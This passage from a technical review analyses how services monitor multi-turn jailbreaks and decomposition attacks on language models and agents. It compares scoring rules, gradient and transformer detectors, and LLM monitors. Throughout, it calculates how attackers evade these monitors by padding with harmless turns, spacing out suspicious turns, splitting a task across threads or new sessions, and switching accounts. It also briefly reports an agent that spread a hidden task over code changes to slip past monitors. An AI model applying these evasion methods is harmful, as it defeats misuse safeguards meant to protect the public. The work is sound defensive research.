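If the score is the maximum over all turns, the service can reduce false alarms by raising the single-turn limit. Giving each harmless turn at most a 1 in 4,000 chance of reaching the limit is enough to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations within 200 turns, even if mistakes cluster. But the higher limit also lets an attacker send more suspicious turns without an alarm. If the service doesn't know how long a conversation will last, it has to divide the 5% over an unlimited number of turns. The chance allowed per turn must then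 shrink towards zero, so an attacker who waits long enough faces a limit that almost no turn reaches.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) analyzes a test of this kind that runs an AI system for a fixed number of episodes, *H*, and counts those that contain a safety failure. The test caps the chance of a false alarm as long as the probability of a failure never exceeds a reference rate when nobody is attacking. Before an alarm, the number of failures can exceed the expected number by at most about √(*HL*/2), where *L* depends mostly on the alarm threshold. Planning for four times as many episodes therefore roughly doubles the number of extra failures an attacker could cause before an alarm.

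Another approach caps the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the record becomes. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes one such test, E-valuator, which looks for runs where a language model fails its task. After each step, it divides the probability of the scores so far in a failed run by their probability in a successful one, and raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 1/α. The chance of ever flagging a successful run is then at most α. The designer has to estimate the probabilities from a sample. One variant accepts a less certain guarantee so that it raises alarms more readily.

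The test would need a very low α to detect misuse. Suppose each suspicious turn multiplies the ratio by four and each harmless turn halves it. With α at 5%, the threshold is 20, and an attacker reaches it on the third suspicious turn. With α at one in 10,000, which the base rate requires, the threshold is 10,000, and the attacker reaches it on the seventh.

Padding works well against this test, since two harmless turns cancel one suspicious turn. Ten harmless opening turns reduce the ratio to 1/1,024, so the attacker reaches the threshold of 20 on the eighth suspicious turn instead of the third. A floor, like the one in a CUSUM, would remove this advantage but also the guarantee. A CUSUM will raise a false alarm if a harmless conversation runs long enough. Yan and colleagues cite a proof that CUSUM has the shortest detection delay for a given false alarm rate, but the proof assumes that the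 measurements change once and stay changed. An attacker who pads keeps switching back to harmless turns.

### Decay by the clock, top scores and paired totals

If the total decays with time, padding is useless, but an attacker can still wait. Suppose the total halves every 24 hours and the threshold is 1.5. An attacker who sends one turn a day, each scoring 0.5, never pushes the total above 1.0. The median task in the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues has seven steps, so this attacker would finish it within a week.

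Clock-based decay also penalises heavy users. Suppose someone writes 50 harmless turns in a short sitting each day, and the turns score 0.02 on average. Each sitting adds 1.0 to the total, which peaks at about 2.0, above the threshold. With ten such turns a day, the total peaks at 0.4. A service can correct this by subtracting an allowance for each turn, but then padding lowers the total again.

Summing only the *k* highest turn scores keeps many small scores from adding up to a large total. With *k* at five, a conversation in which every turn scores 0.02 never totals more than 0.1. Padding can't remove a high score from the top five, and an honest user can send one odd turn without being flagged. If 0.5% of harmless turns score 0.5 and the rest score close to zero, it takes three odd turns to reach a threshold of 1.5. The rule then flags 1.4% of harmless conversations at 100 turns and 8%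 at 200, compared with 39% and 63% for a rule that reacts to the first odd turn. Length is still a problem, because the rule flags about 88% of harmless conversations by 1,000 turns.

The drawback is that an attacker can send mildly suspicious turns indefinitely, as long as none scores above 0.29, because five scores of 0.29 add up to only 1.45. A smaller *k* raises the score an attacker can repeat in this way, while a very large *k* turns the rule back into a plain sum.

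A service can also keep a fast total to catch bursts and a slow one to catch persistence. For example, the fast total might keep 90% of its value each turn, with a threshold of 1.5, and the slow one 99%, with a threshold of 4. A harmless user averaging 0.02 per turn levels off at 2.0 on the slow total, below its threshold. With the fast total alone, an attacker can make every fourth turn suspicious indefinitely without reaching the threshold. Adding the slow total limits the attacker to every fourteenth turn.

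The slow total is less useful against short tasks. If every fifth turn is suspicious, the slow total raises an alarm on the tenth suspicious turn, at turn 46. A seven-step task would have ended at turn 31. A lower slow threshold would catch shorter tasks, but it would be closer to the level that ordinary users reach.

### Permanent refusal in THRD

A latch makes padding useless after an alarm, but it also makes false alarms block many more turns. In a harmless conversation of 200 turns with a 0.5% chance of a false alarm on each turn, a service that blocks only the flagged turns refuses one turn on average. If the first alarm also blocks every later turn, the average rises to 74.

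*THRD*, the defence against multi-turn jailbreaks that refuses everything after its first refusal, uses language models for three judgements:

- One rates the severity of the current turn, *R*, from 1 to 5.
- Another reads the conversation and decides whether its course is safe.
- A third judges whether the last reply could help someone do harm. It runs only under certain conditions, for instance when the current turn has medium severity, and only after the user has received the reply, so its judgement affects the next turn.

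The score for a turn is

*F* = *R* + (1 − (*R* − 1)/4) × Ω.

Ω combines two judgements from the previous turn, one of the history and one of the reply. It is the square root of a weighted sum of their squares, where a safe judgement counts as zero and an unsafe one as a fixed positive value. The attenuation factor in front of Ω gives history less weight when the current turn is more severe, for instance half at severity 3.

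A score of up to 2.0 gets a normal reply, one above 2.0 and up to 3.5 gets a reply with safety restrictions, and anything higher gets a refusal. If Ω were 2, for example, a turn of severity 3 would score 4.0 and be refused, but with a clean history it would score 3.0 and get a restricted reply. A turn of severity 1 would score 3.0 instead of 1.0. History alone can cause a turn of severity 1 to be refused only if Ω exceeds 2.5.

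The system then adds its fixed penalty if the score has not fallen over three turns. Three equal scores meet this condition, so an innocent conversation that stays at 1 gets the penalty too. The conversation still receives normal replies if the penalty is 1 or less.

The score, which the paper calls "time-evolving", takes old evidence into account only through a model that rereads the conversation at each turn. The formula keeps no running total, so old evidence counts for as long as that model still classifies the conversation as unsafe. Rereading makes the system slow. Checking each turn takes about 15 seconds with Qwen2.5-7B and 22 seconds with Llama-3-8B, and rereading the history takes up 63% and 78% of that time, respectively.

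The researchers tested the defence on both models against two automated attacks. X-Teaming uses several cooperating AI agents, while Tempest explores many branches of a conversation. The researchers compared the defence with PROACT and SAGE, two single-turn defences that they applied separately at every turn. The attack columns show the attack success rate on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Over-refusal is the share of prompts refused on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

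| Model and defence | X-Teaming | Tempest | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 100% | 84.3% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PROACT | 63.5% | 2.6% | 19.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SAGE | 86.2% | 4.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, THRD | 4.0% | 2.1% | 12.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, none | 86.7% | 84.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, PROACT | 47.4% | 2.4% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, SAGE | 17.5% | 6.7% | 99.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, THRD | 1.6% | 0.6% | 18.8% |

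On a second collection, AdvBench, the attacks' success rates against THRD were between 0.2% and 1.3%. THRD was clearly better than the single-turn defences at stopping X-Teaming, but only slightly better than PROACT at stopping Tempest.

Removing the latch raised X-Teaming's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 1.59% to 5.15%, so some attackers do recover after a refusal, but most of the protection comes from other parts of the defence. Without the judgement of the conversation's history, the rate rose to 26.07%.

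It is harder to tell whether the attenuation helps. In a test using Tempest and 100 AdvBench requests, giving history full weight at every severity lowered the attack success rate from 0.57% to 0.32% on Qwen2.5-7B but raised it from 0.85% to 1.91% on Llama-3-8B. With only 100 requests, these differences are too small to show that the attenuation helps.

The test without the latch supports the argument that re-evaluating later turns would help attackers. *THRD* also argues that once the system has identified a conversation as malicious, later turns are likely to continue the same attack. This holds if the identification was correct, which it always was in the multi-turn tests because every conversation was an attack. In ordinary traffic, misuse is rare, so most alarms are false and the turns after a typical alarm come from an honest user.

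The tests don't measure how this affects honest users, because XSTest consists of single prompts and a refusal there has no later turns to block. On Qwen2.5-7B, the defence refused 2.8 percentage points more XSTest prompts than the model did alone. The researchers traced the excess refusals mainly to the severity rating, which reacts to individual words such as "kill" in a programmer's request to kill a process. If each such prompt had an independent 2.8% chance of triggering the latch, a programmer who sent ten of them would have a 25% chance of having the rest of the conversation blocked.

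The researchers argue that the latch suits settings where security matters more than convenience, but concede that it may be "overly conservative for general-purpose systems". They suggest a reversible version as future work.

### Ways to undo an alarm

Human review is the obvious way to make a latch reversible, but the number of false alarms limits its use. With a million ten-turn conversations a day, the rule with a 0.5% error rate would produce about 49,000 false alarms. At five minutes per review, the service would need about 500 full-time reviewers, who would see one real attack for every 490 cases.

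Letting users appeal reduces the workload, since only contested blocks need a review. But it also gives attackers a second chance, because a reviewer who reads a blocked decomposition attack may find nothing wrong with it and lift the block. The reviewer needs to see why the cumulative score rose. To show this, Mishra and colleagues propose a "decision certificate", which lists the signals that contributed most and summarises how the conversation changed.

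They also recommend hysteresis, which keeps the alarm on until the score has stayed low for some time. In the earlier example, two harmless turns cleared the alarm on a decaying sum of 1.72. If the alarm cleared only after ten consecutive turns below 0.5, the attacker would need 21 harmless turns. A program can easily send that many, so a waiting period measured in hours would deter attackers more, but honest users would have to wait just as long.

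A service can also escalate its response to an alarm gradually. Mishra and colleagues suggest that it first warn the user and ask about their purpose, then require extra confirmation or authentication, then switch to a more cautious model, and end the session only if the risk persists. After a false alarm at the first stage, an honest user only has to explain their purpose, but an attacker can easily make up an explanation.

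### How the Conversational Risk Accumulation framework ages evidence

These proposals are part of a larger design by Mishra and colleagues, the Conversational Risk Accumulation framework. Its basic score is a weighted average of three signals, each of which treats the past differently:

- Drift, with a weight of 0.35, measures how far the current conversation has moved from the user's original purpose. It compares only the start with the present.
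- Information accumulation, with a weight of 0.45, tracks what the model has revealed about each person, organisation or place, and gives sensitive facts more weight. In the basic version, it never removes anything.
- The refusal trend, with a weight of 0.20, measures whether the model has been refusing less often over the last six turns. Older turns have no effect.

For very long sessions, the designers recommend three ways to limit the information record: giving facts less weight as they age, keeping only the riskiest entries and the most recent ones, and merging less sensitive items. These measures save memory, but they poorly suit the signal's purpose because users keep what they have learned. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that a short window could miss something that appears at turn 5 and returns at turn 45, and they say that finding good strategies for pruning and decay is an open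 problem.

Their experiments don't test ageing of this kind. Every session in their own benchmark has eight user turns, and they score each session by its highest value at any turn, so later fading could not change the result. These sessions also leave little time for the refusal trend to register a decline, because its six-turn window means it needs at least six turns after the model's refusals start to fall. When they timed the signals on longer sessions, computing time rose from 73 milliseconds per turn at eight turns to 1.7 seconds at 128, because the signals reprocess the growing conversation.

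They also trained a small neural network, CRA-Net, to replace the weighted average. It carries a summary from turn to turn, and training on examples determines what the summary keeps. Their closest published test of padding uses attacks that place one harmful request among long harmless turns. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the weighted average scored 0.255, so it usually ranked harmless sessions as riskier than the attacks. CRA-Net scored 0.974 when its training data included attacks of this kind and 0.636 when it didn't. Thresholds that Mishra and colleagues set on such synthetic sessions could also produce many false alarms on real chats.

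They also describe a more direct test, which inserts harmless turns between a user's requests and measures how much the score changes and how much the alarm is delayed. Their tables don't include the results of this test.

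## Do models that read the whole conversation resist padding and mixed topics?

A model that reads the whole conversation can resist padding better than a fixed formula because it can learn to give harmless turns little weight. Harmless text can still weaken its score, because the model has to condense everything it reads into a few numbers, and harmless text changes them. If the model can read only a limited amount, harmless text also uses up that space. When several subjects alternate, the model has to link related requests before it can recognise their purpose.

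Many detectors turn text into a vector, a list of numbers pictured here as an arrow, and measure how closely it aligns with a direction associated with harm. They usually use cosine similarity, which is 1 for arrows pointing the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. As a simplified case, suppose one suspicious turn adds an arrow of length 1 in the harmful direction, and each of *n* harmless turns adds one of the same length at right angles to all the others. The combined arrow then has a cosine similarity of 1/√(*n* + 1) with the harmful direction. Three harmless turns halve the score, and fifteen reduce it to a quarter. Averaging the scores of individual turns would lower the result faster, to a quarter after only three harmless turns.

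Real detectors don't combine turns this neatly, so researchers have to measure how much harmless text weakens each one.

### A gradient score over longer and longer windows

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, adapted a detector called GradSafe, which other researchers had built for single prompts. GradSafe adds the start of a compliant reply, "Sure", to the prompt and computes a gradient, which describes how small changes to the language model's parameters would affect the probability of that reply. Harmful prompts tend to produce similar gradients in a small set of parameters. The score of a text *x* is

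*S*(*x*) = cos(gradient for *x*, **g**),

where **g** is the average gradient for a set of prompts known to be harmful.

At every turn, Sheta and colleagues join the latest *W* user turns into one text and score it. The conversation's score is the highest of these scores. With *W* = 1, the detector scores each user turn separately, so padding can't lower the maximum. With larger windows, it scores a suspicious turn together with the user turns around it. The team also tested a version that joins all the user turns and scores them once. None of the versions includes the model's replies.

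The attacks were 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people. The 2,000 harmless conversations were sampled from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT logs, to match the attacks in length. The table gives recall at a 10% false positive rate and ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. A ROC-AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The gradients came from Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5-7B, two open language models.

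| User turns per window | Llama, ROC-AUC | Llama, recall | Qwen, ROC-AUC | Qwen, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.810 | 50.8% | 0.561 | 14.5% |
| 2 | 0.787 | 42.3% | 0.564 | 14.3% |
| 3 | 0.761 | 40.0% | 0.573 | 12.9% |
| 7 | 0.736 | – | 0.555 | 10.1% |
| All | 0.738 | 32.0% | 0.591 | 9.7% |

On Llama, more context made the detector worse. The gap was larger in conversations with at least seven user turns, where the single-turn version had an ROC-AUC of 0.862 and the full-history version 0.741. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution by harmless turns, which add gradients that point away from the harmful direction. These turns were part of how people wrote the attacks, not padding added to defeat the detector. An attacker who optimised against the score might dilute it further.

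On Qwen, the full history had the highest ROC-AUC, and Sheta and colleagues conclude that their dilution explanation doesn't extend to that model. However, recall at a 10% false positive rate fell as the window grew on Qwen too, reaching 9.7% with the full history. Flagging one conversation in ten at random would do about as well. The signal was so weak that the full history's higher ROC-AUC has little practical value.

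Three attempts to repair the detector on Llama also failed. The researchers tried subtracting the effect of the surrounding context, removing directions typical of harmless conversations, and building a reference direction for multi-turn attacks. Each lowered the ROC-AUC, apparently because the harmful signal overlaps with features of ordinary conversation.

### Easy harmless examples and gradual attacks

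The choice of harmless conversations affected the results more than the window size did. In an earlier test, Sheta and colleagues used 183 synthetic harmless conversations about subjects such as cooking and travel. With three-turn windows on Llama, the ROC-AUC was 0.98 with these conversations and 0.76 with real ones from WildChat. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations flagged 90.9% of the WildChat ones.

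Length explains part of this difference, because most of the synthetic conversations had only two turns. Some WildChat conversations also contained jailbreak templates or role play that tested the model's safety rules. The researchers counted these as harmless, so a few of the false positives may have been real attacks. Even so, a service that set its threshold on the synthetic data would have flagged nearly everyone.

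The single-turn version did well against the human-written attacks because most of them contained a turn that looked suspicious by itself. It did much worse against Crescendo, an automated attack that escalates gradually from innocuous requests. On 149 successful Crescendo conversations, the ROC-AUC on Llama was 0.50 with single turns, 0.31 with three-turn windows and 0.32 with the full history. With more than one turn per window, the detector therefore usually ranked a successful attack as safer than an ordinary conversation.

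Sheta and colleagues found that the user turns in these attacks were neutral and formal, while real users sometimes write about sensitive or emotional subjects. The harmful content appeared in the model's replies, which the detector doesn't read. Dilution may have contributed, but it can't explain why the detector did no better than guessing on single turns.

Conversation length may explain some of the effect. The Crescendo conversations averaged about three user turns, while 63% of the harmless ones had four or more. A longer conversation has more windows, and so more chances of a high score. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the full-history version computes only one score per conversation and also ranked the attacks below harmless conversations.

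### Encoding each message separately

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage detector that uses the context of a conversation but first processes each message separately. The first network produces a summary vector for each message and a vector for every token (a word or part of a word). Because this network reads the messages separately, a harmless message can't change how it represents a suspicious one.

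The second network compares the summaries, using their order and who wrote each message. It does this with attention, a mechanism that learns how much weight to give each part of the input. It can also use the individual token vectors, so it can still detect a telling phrase that a summary leaves out. It outputs the probability that the conversation contains a jailbreak.

Hu and colleagues trained the detector on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others, of which 5,856 were attacks. They also removed parts of the second network to see what each contributed.

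| Detector | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| No access to token vectors | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| No comparison between summaries | 78.3% | 3.0% |
| Plain average of the summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, latest four turns only | 36.2% | 3.4% |

The comparison with a plain average is the most relevant to padding, because an average gives harmless messages as much weight as suspicious ones. Replacing the average with attention raised recall by 16.5 percentage points and reduced false positives. But averaging also discards the order of the messages, so dilution may not explain the whole difference.

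The comparison with Claude and Llama gives the new detector an advantage. Hu and colleagues trained it on eight kinds of attack, and the test includes generated conversations of several of those kinds. The general-purpose models had no such training. The researchers removed test conversations that repeated the openings or endings of training conversations, but this didn't remove the attack patterns the detector had been trained on.

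Despite the title, Hu and colleagues give no separate results for long conversations. Their test includes 729 attacks that resemble padding, in which a single adversarial message appears late in an otherwise harmless conversation. The 268 longest of these have between 19 and 31 messages. The detector missed about 465 attacks across the whole test, which could include all 268. It probably caught many of them, because the training data included 903 attacks built the same way, but we can't tell how many from the overall recall.

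Hu and colleagues also compared the attention weights in 500 attacks and 500 safe conversations. In safe conversations, the first three messages received about 40% of the attention between summaries. In attacks, the weight was spread more evenly, and later messages received more of it. They interpret this as a sign that the model has learned to detect escalation. But if the attacks in the sample were longer on average, later messages would receive more weight for that reason alone.

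### Padding can fill the available space

The detector by Hu and colleagues reads only the latest 24 messages, or about twelve exchanges between the user and the model. If an attacker needs seven steps and puts three harmless exchanges between each step and the next, the detector reads at most three of the steps at once. A service that scores the conversation at every turn still has a chance to catch each step as it arrives, but the detector never reads the whole task together. The padding-like tests don't test this weakness because the adversarial message comes late in the conversation.

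Each message is also limited to 256 tokens, somewhat under 200 English words. The test conversations average about 210 tokens per message, so many messages probably exceed the limit. Any text cut from a message has no effect on the score.

These limits keep the detector's computation manageable. In a standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, attention compares every token with every other one. Reading 24 messages of 256 tokens as one text requires 37.7 million comparisons in each layer. Reading them separately requires 1.6 million in the first stage, plus a small number in the second. A larger window would hold more of the attack, but the attacker could add more padding.

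### Harmless requests between harmful steps

The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues contains the most direct test of mixed topics. Its 582 harmful tasks come from DecomposedHarm, which adapted harmful tasks for AI agents into sequences of human-checked, seemingly benign sub-tasks. An open model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, wrote the agent's replies and simulated the results of its tool calls. For the mixed version, the researchers inserted harmless requests at random into about half of the gaps between harmful ones and regenerated the conversations with Gemma, which raised the average length from 30 messages to 42.

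The harmless requests came from a benign task paired with each harmful one. Some of these requests barely changed the subject. In 94 mixed conversations, two neighbouring user messages were nearly identical because both tasks opened with a similar request for information.

Pramod and colleagues compared several ways of prompting a model to monitor the agent. One monitor received only the agent's current message. Two received the full history; one judged the overall intent of the tasks and the other the agent's latest action. The fourth, called extract-and-evaluate, used one call to select suspicious quotations from the history and a second call to score them, given only the quotations and the first user message.

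The researchers also measured whether the first flag fell inside a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to a concretely harmful action and closes when it makes the tool call that completes the attacker's goal. The median window is ten messages long. The table shows results for the original and mixed conversations combined, with Gemma as the monitor and a false positive rate of at most 10%.

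| Monitor | ROC-AUC | Recall | First flag in harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current message only | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| Full history, overall intent | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| Full history, latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Extract-and-evaluate | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Reading the history greatly improved recall. The monitor of overall intent also had a higher ROC-AUC than the single-message monitor on all nine models that ran both. This looks like the opposite of Sheta and colleagues' result, but the systems use context differently. A language model asked about the purpose of a conversation can relate one request to another, whereas the gradient detector measures how closely the combined text resembles known harmful prompts.

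Mixing topics had little effect. Across the monitors run on Gemma, recall fell by 1 to 5 percentage points and ROC-AUC changed by at most 0.012. On Qwen3.6 27B, recall fell by 2 to 5 points. Extract-and-evaluate still had the best timing on Gemma, with 48% of its first flags inside the harm window, followed by the latest-action monitor with 41%.

Even these small losses may not come from mixing. On Gemma, the single-message monitor's recall fell from 81% to about 76%, although it never reads the inserted requests. The monitors that do read them lost no more recall than that. Recall fell from 97.5% to about 94% for the monitor of overall intent, and from 95% to about 93% for the monitor of the latest action. One possible cause is that Gemma wrote new replies for the mixed conversations, and these may have described the harmful actions less plainly.

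The test was mild. Most of the user's requests still belonged to the attack, and the harmless requests were inserted at random, whereas an attacker would choose their number, position and subject. Pramod and colleagues say that performance on their benchmark does not show whether a model is robust to an intentional adversary.

They also mixed only the harmful conversations and left the harmless comparison set unchanged, so the results don't show how often the monitors would flag honest people who switch subjects. A full-history monitor could give a higher suspicion score to someone who asks about network security, then a crime novel and then a family member's medication than to someone who asks only one of these questions.

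A false positive rate of 10% would also be much too high for ordinary traffic. The researchers chose it because most of their monitors could meet it. For five of the six combinations of main monitor and attack type on Gemma, no threshold could bring the rate down to 2%, because too many harmless conversations received scores at the very top of the scale.

### Early flags and the cost of rereading

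The monitor of overall intent caught the most attacks, but only 17% of its first flags fell inside the harm window. Nearly all the rest were early. The monitor often flagged the user's request one message before the agent committed to acting on it, which the timing measure counts as a failure. When Pramod and colleagues used only the scores on the agent's messages, the share inside the window rose to 41%.

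An early flag can be justified. The researchers examined 21 early flags from three monitors and found that 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or looking for a target's credentials. Only one had nothing harmful behind it. Flags at this stage might be useful to a service that wants to stop misuse, though some preparation has legitimate uses.

Reading the full history takes a lot of compute, and padding adds to it. A monitor that rereads everything after each of *N* equally long messages reads *N*(*N* + 1)/2 messages in total. Mixing lengthened the average conversation by about 40%, from 30 messages to 42, which would almost double the total read, from 465 messages to 903. Pramod and colleagues note that the difference is usually smaller in practice, since messages vary in length and a monitor needn't run after every one.

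More reasoning before each score was a poor use of the extra money. On Gemma, asking for step-by-step reasoning made the monitor's output 49 to 80 times as long and raised the ROC-AUC by at most 0.036. On Qwen3.6, it lowered the ROC-AUC for all four types of prompt tested.

Giving a monitor more history isn't always enough either. Pramod and colleagues describe an experiment by Hills and colleagues (2026) in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over several proposed code changes. The agent evaded monitors that only received more history, and the only monitor that caught it kept a record of suspicious signs as they built up. Keeping this record separates the search for relevant evidence from the final judgement, much as extract-and-evaluate does.

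### Sorting requests into threads

A service can apply the same idea to mixed topics by sorting requests into threads, one for each task the user seems to be working on, and scoring each thread separately. Harmless requests about other subjects then no longer dilute the suspicious ones. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, argues that what a monitor has to observe depends on where the attacker places the harmful intent. The dialogue history is enough for some attacks, but others require analyzing related branches together.

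Sorting turns into threads could remove the advantage of spacing out suspicious turns. In the earlier example, where every fifth turn scored 0.5 and the rest scored zero, the decaying sum and the CUSUM never raised an alarm. If the service put the suspicious turns in their own thread and lowered that thread's score only when the thread received a new turn, both rules would raise an alarm on the fourth suspicious turn, which is turn 16 of the conversation.

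However, sorting errors can split the evidence across threads. Suppose a task has seven steps that each score 0.5, and the service adds up the scores in each thread and raises an alarm when a total reaches 1.5. An alarm then requires at least three steps in the same thread. The results below assume that the service places each step in the main thread with a fixed probability, and that every misplaced step ends up in a thread with no other suspicious turns.

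| Chance of placing a step correctly | Attacks that raise an alarm |
|---|---|
| 70% | 97% |
| 50% | 77% |
| 30% | 35% |

A plain sum over the whole conversation would catch all the attacks in this example, but it would also add up everything an honest user does. Sorting messages by task lets a service keep old evidence for each task without adding odd messages from unrelated ones.

These calculations also assume that the sorter's errors are random. An attacker can make those errors more frequent by looking for steps that seem unrelated. Each new thread then works like a new session, because its score starts from zero. With a threshold of 1.5 per thread, an attacker who spreads a task over five threads can accumulate a total score of almost 7.5 without triggering an alarm.

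The opposite error is grouping unrelated requests into one thread. If an honest user sends three odd messages on different subjects, each scoring 0.5, correct sorting leaves each thread at 0.5. Grouping the messages together gives a total of 1.5 and raises an alarm. Sorting by vocabulary would be particularly prone to this error, since a crime novel and a question about home security may share many words.

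A service can limit both problems by scoring the whole conversation as well as each thread, with a higher threshold for the whole-conversation score. A task that the sorter splits across threads could still trigger the overall alarm if its scores don't fade too quickly. But the extra alarm adds false positives.

### Recording capabilities instead of topics

A service could keep a capability record, which lists what each reply would help the user do, instead of sorting requests by topic. Suppose a harmful task needs four components from different fields. A topic sorter might split the requests into four threads, but a capability record would list all four components under the same task, and padding would not change that list.

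To build such a record, designers need to know which combinations of components are dangerous, so a new kind of attack may not match any entry. Some components are also common. If three of the four are ordinary programming tasks, the records of many professional programmers would be almost complete before they did anything suspicious. Deleting common components from the list would reduce false alarms but make an attacker's progress harder to detect.

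The record is most useful if the service checks it before delivering the next reply. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes a related approach, a learned monitor called TurnGate that reads the history together with the candidate response and blocks at the earliest turn that would enable harm. In the example with four components, such a monitor should allow the first three replies and block the fourth, even if the fourth looks harmless alone.

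Reading the candidate response also addresses a weakness of the gradient detector, because in Crescendo attacks the harmful content appears in the replies. *THRD* judges replies too, but only after the user has received them. It argues that one partly helpful reply rarely amounts to a complete violation and mainly shows where the conversation is heading. That argument is weaker at the end of a decomposition attack, where a single reply can supply the last missing component.

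TurnGate still has to find the earlier components in the history, so padding and mixed topics could affect it as they affect other learned detectors. *Cognitive Firewall* criticises TurnGate and similar defences for reducing the conversation to a single score. It instead proposes separate checks for intent, context and consistency before the model answers, and a fourth for the finished response. Any check can block the turn, so a reassuring result on one can't cancel a worrying result on another. But the false alarms of all four checks add up.

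Checking the next reply also can't distinguish an attacker from an honest user who needs the same components. Blocking the fourth component would be an over-refusal if the user is honest.

Pramod and colleagues tested a related source of false alarms by making copies of 548 harmful conversations in which the agent refuses at the first concretely harmful step. With Gemma as the monitor, at thresholds that allowed up to 10% false positives on ordinary conversations, the single-message monitor flagged 28% of these copies, the monitor of the latest action 47% and the monitor of overall intent 95%. The monitor of overall intent gave the refusals an average score of 9.3 out of 10, while the other two flagged only turns before the refusals.

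A check of the next reply should therefore judge what that reply would add, using the history only to work out what the user already has. If it judges the whole conversation again, it may block a refusal or a safe answer because of earlier requests.

The check also delays replies, because the service has to finish and check the whole reply before showing any of it, whereas most chat services display words as the model produces them. With agents, the check fits more conveniently between the model proposing a tool call and the software carrying it out. The delay is also easier to justify there because, as Sheta and colleagues point out, a single agent response can start irreversible actions.

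## What does a new session erase?

When a user opens a new session, the language model no longer has the earlier conversation. The monitor can also lose its running score, unless the service stores that score, or the text used to compute it, outside the conversation. The service can use this record only if it can link the new session to the earlier one, and opening a new session can remove that link.

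Attackers make up for the lost context by bringing earlier results into the new session. Storing the running score under the user's account keeps it from resetting when a new session starts, but an attacker can still escape it by using a new account that the service can't link to the old one.

Structure, timing and writing style are more useful than per-session detector scores for linking sessions from the same attack campaign. A method in *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* that compares these features ranked two sessions from the same campaign as more similar than an unrelated pair about 82% of the time. Linking sessions by their detector scores alone gave results close to guessing.

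### A fresh allowance for every session

In a single session of *T* turns, an attacker who avoids an alarm must keep the total turn score below *h* + *kT* under a CUSUM with threshold *h* and allowance *k*. If the service scores each session separately, the same limit applies to each one. Adding the limits for *S* sessions with *T* turns in all gives

total turn score < *S*·*h* + *kT*.

The attacker still gains only *k* per turn, but gets the initial amount *h* once per session. The same addition gives *S*·*h* + (1 − γ)*h*(*T* − *S*) for the decaying sum and *S*·*h* for the plain sum. The table shows the limits for 100 turns with *h* = 1.5, *k* = 0.1 and γ = 0.9.

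| Aggregation rule | One session | Five sessions | Ten sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| CUSUM | 11.5 | 17.5 | 25 |
| Decaying sum | 16.35 | 21.75 | 28.5 |

The plain sum withstands padding best, but resets weaken it the most in relative terms. Using ten sessions raises its limit tenfold and roughly doubles the CUSUM's. Resets don't raise the limit for an average at all, because an attacker can already dilute earlier harm within a single session. If the average stays below 0.3 in every session, the total over 100 turns stays below 30, whether the attacker uses one session or fifty.

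In one session, the CUSUM forces an attacker to spread a seven-step task, with each step scoring 0.5, over 21 turns. Three steps in a row bring the CUSUM only to 1.2, so an attacker who resets it by opening a new session after every third step finishes in seven turns, without padding. A thirteen-step task takes 13 turns in five sessions instead of 51 turns in one. If every step gets its own session, the CUSUM never exceeds 0.4, and only the limit on single turns constrains the attacker.

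With these settings, one reset helps the attacker as much as fifteen harmless turns, since *h*/*k* = 15. A reset can also hurt the attacker, because explaining the background again in the new session may make that turn look more suspicious. Decomposition attacks mostly avoid this problem, since each piece is written to make sense alone.

A new session also escapes a latch that applies to one conversation, such as the permanent refusal in *THRD*. Honest users also start new sessions to get back to work after a false alarm, so a service that extends the latch to the whole account needs another way to correct its mistakes.

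### Keeping the score with the account

If each session on an account starts from the CUSUM value where the last one ended, they count as one long session. The limit returns to *h* + *kT*, which is 11.5 instead of 25 in the ten-session example, and the seven-step task again takes 21 turns. An attacker with several unconnected accounts still gets *h* once per account.

A service can also carry over only part of the score. If each session starts with a fraction ρ of the previous value, the limit becomes

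total turn score < *h* + (1 − ρ)(*S* − 1)*h* + *kT*.

With ρ = 0.5, each reset grants the attacker half an allowance, and the limit for ten sessions is 18.25.

The argument for carrying over only part of a score is that an account can last for years, which makes every weakness of long records worse. Suppose a security professional's turns all score 0.12. The CUSUM rises to 0.4 over a 20-turn session, and it never raises an alarm if each session starts from zero. If the service carries over the full score, the CUSUM reaches 1.5 during the fourth session.

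### From a single number to the full record

The information a service keeps between sessions has to cover every session whose answers the attacker combines. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) therefore argues that detection has to work across separate user contexts. Sun and colleagues point out that monitors with a memory have done well in tests where they could see the whole history across which the attacker shared responses.

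A few numbers or short lists can be enough if they record the right things. *NEXUS* (2026), a safety layer for AI agents that use tools, stores four items between steps: which entities the agent has exposed, which permissions it has accumulated, how often it has repeated an unsafe attempt, and its running cost. On 120 sessions written for the test, NEXUS caught all 95 unsafe turns with this memory and none without it. Neither version flagged any of the 25 legitimate sessions, but with so few, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 14%.

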